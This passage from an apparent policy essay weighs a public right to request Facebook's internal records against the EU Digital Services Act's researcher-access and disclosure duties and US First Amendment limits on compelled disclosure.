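Privacy is a concern because most of what a platform holds is about its users. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, a researcher's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, which then reached a political consultancy. Redaction deals with much of the problem for policies, audits and memos, but it works badly on collections of posts, because readers can often recognise people from what they wrote. Asking third parties for consent, as the ICANN subgroup proposed, is practical for a supplier named in a contract but impractical for a million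 users. A public right to request therefore seems suitable for documents and statistics, while data on individual users should go to vetted researchers, if to anyone.

**Trade secrets.** Competitors would file requests, and spammers would want to know exactly how Facebook ranks posts. A harm test handles clear cases. For example, Facebook could withhold the current weights in its ranking system but release a three-year-old study of how an earlier version affected teenagers. In less clear cases, the company will know far more than the board about how much a disclosure would harm it, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. The board would therefore need engineers as well as lawyers, which is another reason its funding matters.

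ICANN's experience is reassuring about the cost of a request system, but it is a limited guide to what Facebook would face. The log in ICANN's *DIDP Requests and Responses* contains 33 requests for 2015, the busiest year, and only 18 for the five years from 2021 to 2025. Hardly anyone outside the domain industry has heard of ICANN, while Facebook has around three billion users. US federal agencies receive more than a million FOIA requests a year, many of them from people who want their own immigration files. The equivalent at Facebook would be users asking why it removed their posts. Those questions belong in the ordinary appeals process, and a request system that accepted them would soon handle little else. Even without them, the system could be expensive, but Meta had revenue of more than $160 billion in 2024 and could pay for it. A small platform might not be able to, so it would make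 sense to limit the scheme to the largest platforms.

Every request system attracts some vexatious requests, made to harass or obstruct. ICANN's log also shows how hard it is to identify them from numbers alone. The Centre for Internet and Society filed 17 of the 25 requests in 2016, ten of them on one day. The group was researching how ICANN worked and published criticism of what it found, but an official might have called its requests abuse. The subgroup proposed that someone other than the staff handling requests should check each refusal of a request as vexatious. This seems right and would add little work.

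A platform's request system would probably also give people with lawyers an unfair advantage, unless its staff actually helped everyone else. Domain Incite noted that lawyers often use ICANN's policy to gather documents before a formal dispute. Research by Sarah Clayton, which ICANNWiki summarises, found that ICANN rarely refused law firms' requests as burdensome, because the firms tended to ask for precise information about a specific case.

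FOIA's own delays make it a poor model for answering requests promptly. Fixed time limits help somewhat. According to Domain Incite, ICANN nearly always replied on exactly the thirtieth day, which suggests that it met the deadline but did not try to reply sooner. ICANN's amended procedure provides no consequence for missing the second deadline. A platform's board could treat a late answer as a refusal and hear the appeal at once, with a faster track for requests tied to an election. Publishing frequently requested records in advance would help more, because nobody would have to wait for them.

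The objection I find hardest to answer is that a request system could leave fewer records to request. Employees who expect outsiders to read their research may write less of it down, or a company may stop commissioning research that could embarrass it. Frances Haugen could reveal what Facebook knew about Instagram and teenage girls only because Facebook had studied the question. Governments have the same temptation, but they usually have laws that require officials to keep records, and they cannot easily stop studying the things they are responsible for. The ICANN subgroup recommended that staff make a written record whenever they settle a significant part of a decision orally. Such a rule might preserve the reasons for a decision, but it would not make Facebook investigate a harm it preferred not to know about. Someone outside the company would have to require that research.

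## How the proposal compares with European and American disclosure law

European law already requires some of that research. The Digital Services Act, which the EU passed in 2022, makes the largest platforms assess every year what harm their services might do, and publish the results. Karanicolas's abstract does not mention the Act, which was still a draft when his article appeared, although Article 31 of that draft already included a right to data for researchers. *The Keys to the Kingdom*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, had called for such a right in November 2020, shortly before the European Commission proposed one. The finished Act deals with much the same problem as Karanicolas's proposal, but it opens internal records mainly to researchers and regulators.

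### What the DSA makes platforms disclose

The heaviest duties apply to very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and which the Commission has designated as such. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission added Reddit and Roblox in August 2026, along with ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine. The main disclosure duties are these:

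- Under Articles 15, 24 and 42, platforms publish transparency reports on their moderation. The largest do so twice a year, on a common template that makes companies easier to compare.
- Article 17 entitles a user whose post a platform removes or restricts to a statement of reasons, including the rule applied and whether software made the decision. Under Article 24, platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database.
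- Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep a searchable repository of all advertisements, political or not, for a year after they last ran. It covers who paid, whom they targeted and how many people they reached.
- Articles 34 and 37 require yearly assessments of "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and independent audits. Article 42 requires platforms to publish both.
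- Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish some information that people would have to request under Karanicolas's system. Under Article 42, platforms must report how many moderators they have for each official EU language and how accurate their automated moderation is in each. The Act does not require these figures for other languages, such as Amharic. Platforms have published staffing by language in Europe since 2023, which weakens the objection that propagandists would exploit such figures.

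Under the EU's Digital Services Act, companies can cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the risk assessments and audits they publish. They must give regulators the full text and explain the cuts. The Act gives readers no way to appeal against a cut, but an information commission would hear such appeals.

### A researcher's application

Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can already see on the platform, which researchers want in bulk. Article 40(4) covers non-public data. *Finally Access*, by Ohme and Seiling, gives as examples records of what users saw, moderation records and recommendation metrics. The Weizenbaum Institute also lists internal documentation, which is the part of this route most like freedom of information law.

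Suppose a political scientist in Lisbon wants Facebook's internal tests of how a ranking change affected political posts before an election. Under the delegated act, which contains the detailed rules the Commission adopted in July 2025, Facebook must publish an overview of the data it holds, and she can consult this first. She then applies through an online portal. She must show that she belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the work and can keep the data secure. She must also disclose her funding, promise to publish her results free of charge, and explain why she needs these particular data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a platform's efforts to reduce one.

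The applicant can send her application to the Portuguese regulator for a first opinion, but the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. It has 80 working days to send Facebook a "reasoned request" or tell her why it will not.

Facebook then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing them would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator rules within another 15 days, after which Facebook can still seek mediation. If the request stands, Facebook sends the researcher the data or lets her analyse them in a secure environment. NetLab UFRJ's *Regulating Data Transparency in Social Media* explains that this second option gives her access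 through a virtual environment and that she does not receive the raw data.

Even without mediation, the process could take nearly five months. The ICANN subgroup that Karanicolas helped lead would have allowed 60 days at most.

| | DSA, public data: Article 40(12) | DSA, non-public data: Article 40(4) | Karanicolas's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Researchers who meet set conditions, including those at non-profit groups | Vetted researchers at research organisations | The public |
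| For what purpose | Research on systemic risks in the EU | The same, or research on how platforms reduce those risks | No purpose specified |
| What they can obtain | Data already visible on the platform | Non-public data, including internal documents | Data "open by default", subject to exceptions |
| Who decides | The platform, under the Commission's supervision | A national regulator | The platform, with a board overseeing it |
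| Penalty for wrongful refusal | Fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover | The same | None specified |

The DSA is better than Karanicolas's proposal for studying how a platform behaves. Leerssen (2024), in *Outside the Black Box*, calls this "platform observability" and distinguishes it from attempts to open up the algorithms themselves. A researcher with millions of records can find a pattern that no employee wrote down. The DSA's secure environment also lets researchers study data on individual users, which a public request system could not safely release.

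A request system would be better than the DSA for finding out what a company knew and whom it dealt with. A newspaper reporter who wants Facebook's contracts with moderation firms, or its emails with a government ministry, would normally not qualify for access under the DSA. A Kenyan academic could apply, but only to study risks in the EU. Even a qualified researcher has to justify a request before seeing the material, while a FOIA requester doesn't have to prove a need for it. In *Seeing in the dark*, Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for a broad reading of the DSA's access rules because the requirement that data be "necessary and proportionate" may hinder research.

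### How the DSA has worked so far

It is hard to find out how many Article 40(4) applications regulators have received or granted. The delegated act took effect on 29 October 2025, so the first decisions were not due until early 2026. NetLab UFRJ concludes that the practical outcomes "remain to be evaluated over time".

There is more evidence on public data, and most of it is discouraging. The Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year of access, researchers met inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data. Burnat and Davidson (2025) audited restrictions on platforms' APIs in *The Accountability Paradox* and described a growing gap between what the law requires and what platforms provide. NetLab UFRJ partly blames the wording of Article 40(12), which in practice lets platforms design the application process and set restrictive conditions.

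On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision finding a breach of the Digital Services Act. The grounds were X's restrictions on researchers' access to data, its advertising repository and its misleading blue checkmarks. X's terms forbade researchers from scraping, or automatically collecting, public posts, and its official procedure made access harder, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Keller considers the right to scrape one of the Act's simplest and most critical transparency rules.

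Enforcement against X has been slow. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's compliance plan in July 2026, and Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that X has six months to carry it out. Researchers may therefore have to wait until January 2027 for X to comply, more than three years after the investigation began. X is also challenging the fine with the US government's support, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

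In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, and that their burdensome procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta's case was still unresolved on 30 November 2026, according to *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting* (Stanciuc, 2026). TikTok settled a separate case about advertising transparency in December 2025 by making binding commitments, which Stanciuc describes as increasingly the Commission's preferred way to end DSA cases. A settlement may produce access sooner than a fine that the company fights in court.

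The risk assessments have been useful at least to the regulator. On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites Meta's first four annual assessments, over which the risk remained largely unchanged. A request for documents could have produced these assessments only if Meta had chosen to write them.

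Companies have challenged the disclosure duties in court too. Amazon won a temporary delay in publishing its advertising repository, but the EU's Court of Justice overturned that delay, as Peers recounts. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's wider case, including its claim that the duties violated its freedom of expression, and Amazon has appealed.

### Why American law is less accommodating

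That argument is more likely to succeed in the United States. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a law that makes a company publish something usually has to pass strict scrutiny, which few laws do. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without adding that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services. The requirement must be reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception, and not unjustified or so burdensome that it chills speech. Several courts have since accepted government interests other than preventing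 deception.

Courts disagree about whether a moderation report is enough like the lawyer's notice in *Zauderer*. In 2022 two federal appeals courts applied that case to Florida and Texas laws that made platforms publish their rules and explain removals. The Eleventh Circuit found most of Florida's disclosure duties probably lawful, but not the duty to give every affected user a "thorough rationale", which carried damages of up to $100,000 per claim. The Fifth Circuit upheld all of Texas's disclosure duties, including the duty to give individual explanations.

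In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set aside both judgments because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered. It did not review the general reporting duties. It told the lower courts to ask whether the duty to give individual explanations would unduly burden expression, as *Zauderer* requires. The majority also said that a platform, much like an editor, engages in expression when it selects and orders posts for a feed such as Facebook's. That helps platforms resist disclosure, because courts protect editors more strongly than advertisers.

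Two months later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they handled such content. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and refused to block the law. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny instead, holding that the reports went beyond the terms of a commercial transaction because they made a company state opinions on contested political subjects. California later agreed not to enforce those provisions.

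The same court had ruled weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, that California probably could not make companies write reports on the risk that children would see harmful material on their services. Article 34 of the DSA requires something similar. In December 2024 a federal trial judge in California went further and blocked a duty to publish even the number of minors who use a platform. New York has a law similar to the one in *X Corp.*, and X sued to stop it in June 2025.

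### Whether a request law could survive

*X Corp.* leaves some room for a law based on requests. The judges suggested that California might have been able to require a sample of removed posts without making the company explain the removals. A freedom of information law likewise requires disclosure of existing records, so a company would not have to define hate speech to answer a request.

A public right to request platform records may be unconstitutional where the records concern how a platform decides what to publish, as many of the most interesting ones do. In *Herbert v. Lando* (1979), the Supreme Court let a man suing for defamation question a television producer about the producer's editorial decisions. But it added that a law opening the editorial process to outsiders merely "to serve some general end such as the public interest" would be unconstitutional. The Court made this remark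 in passing and was discussing journalists, but a public right to request moderation memos closely fits its description. A court that takes *Moody*'s comparison of platforms with editors seriously could apply the remark to Facebook.

A statute would be safer if it covered material further from editorial judgement, such as advertising records, audience figures and correspondence with governments. A law that makes a company publish its trade secrets may also amount to taking its property without compensation.

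The best-known federal bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, avoids some of these risks by giving data to researchers instead of the public. Senators proposed it in December 2021, after Persily drafted a model with nearly the same name, the Platform Transparency and Accountability Act. The National Science Foundation would approve research projects, and the Federal Trade Commission would set privacy rules and enforce access. The bill would also protect researchers and journalists from some lawsuits over collecting public data. It resembles Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act more than FOIA, and Congress has not passed it.

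The case for a mandate rests largely on companies' incentives. In *EU and US legislation seek to open up digital platform data*, Nonnecke and Carlton argue that companies have few legal duties to share data and may have stronger business reasons not to. A law could also penalize companies for providing bad data. Persily recalls that data Facebook gave to researchers contained significant errors, which they discovered only after hundreds of hours of work and, in some cases, after publishing. A law could also resolve Facebook's claim that privacy law and its Cambridge Analytica settlement prevent it from sharing more.

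Officials can demand information from a platform to punish it. In January 2021, days after Twitter banned Donald Trump, the Texas attorney general demanded the company's internal moderation records. Twitter sued, calling this retaliation, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the case as premature. A public request law would be harder to abuse this way because everyone would have the same right, but a hostile official could still file requests.

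Companies may also withdraw a service to avoid a disclosure duty. Google stopped taking political advertisements in Maryland after the state required platforms to publish details of them, and a federal appeals court later blocked the law as it applied to newspapers. NetLab UFRJ reports that Google made a similar decision in Brazil, and that both Google and Meta did so in the EU, where a separate regulation on political advertising adds to the DSA's duties. In Europe, Google also removed its archive of past political advertisements, which left the public with less information than before. This is a serious objection to disclosure rules for political advertising, because platforms can operate without such advertising. Meta could less easily avoid a duty to disclose moderation records, because it cannot run Facebook without moderation.

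### What voluntary adoption would avoid

If Meta adopted a disclosure policy voluntarily, the First Amendment problem would largely disappear, because the amendment restrains governments, not companies. The problem could return if officials threatened Meta into adopting one. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that the government may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech on its behalf, and Meta could make a related argument about coerced disclosure.

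A voluntary policy would be partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, so Meta would take some legal risk if it promised to follow the board's rulings and then ignored them. But it could word the promise loosely or withdraw it with notice. A voluntary policy would also leave in place the privacy restrictions that Facebook says prevent it from sharing user data, although these would rarely justify withholding an internal policy or a staffing figure.

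As a smaller first step than a request system, Meta could publish for every language the moderation figures that Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires it to publish for the EU's official languages. It already knows how to compile them, and because it would be acting voluntarily, no American court would have to decide whether anyone could force it to publish them.
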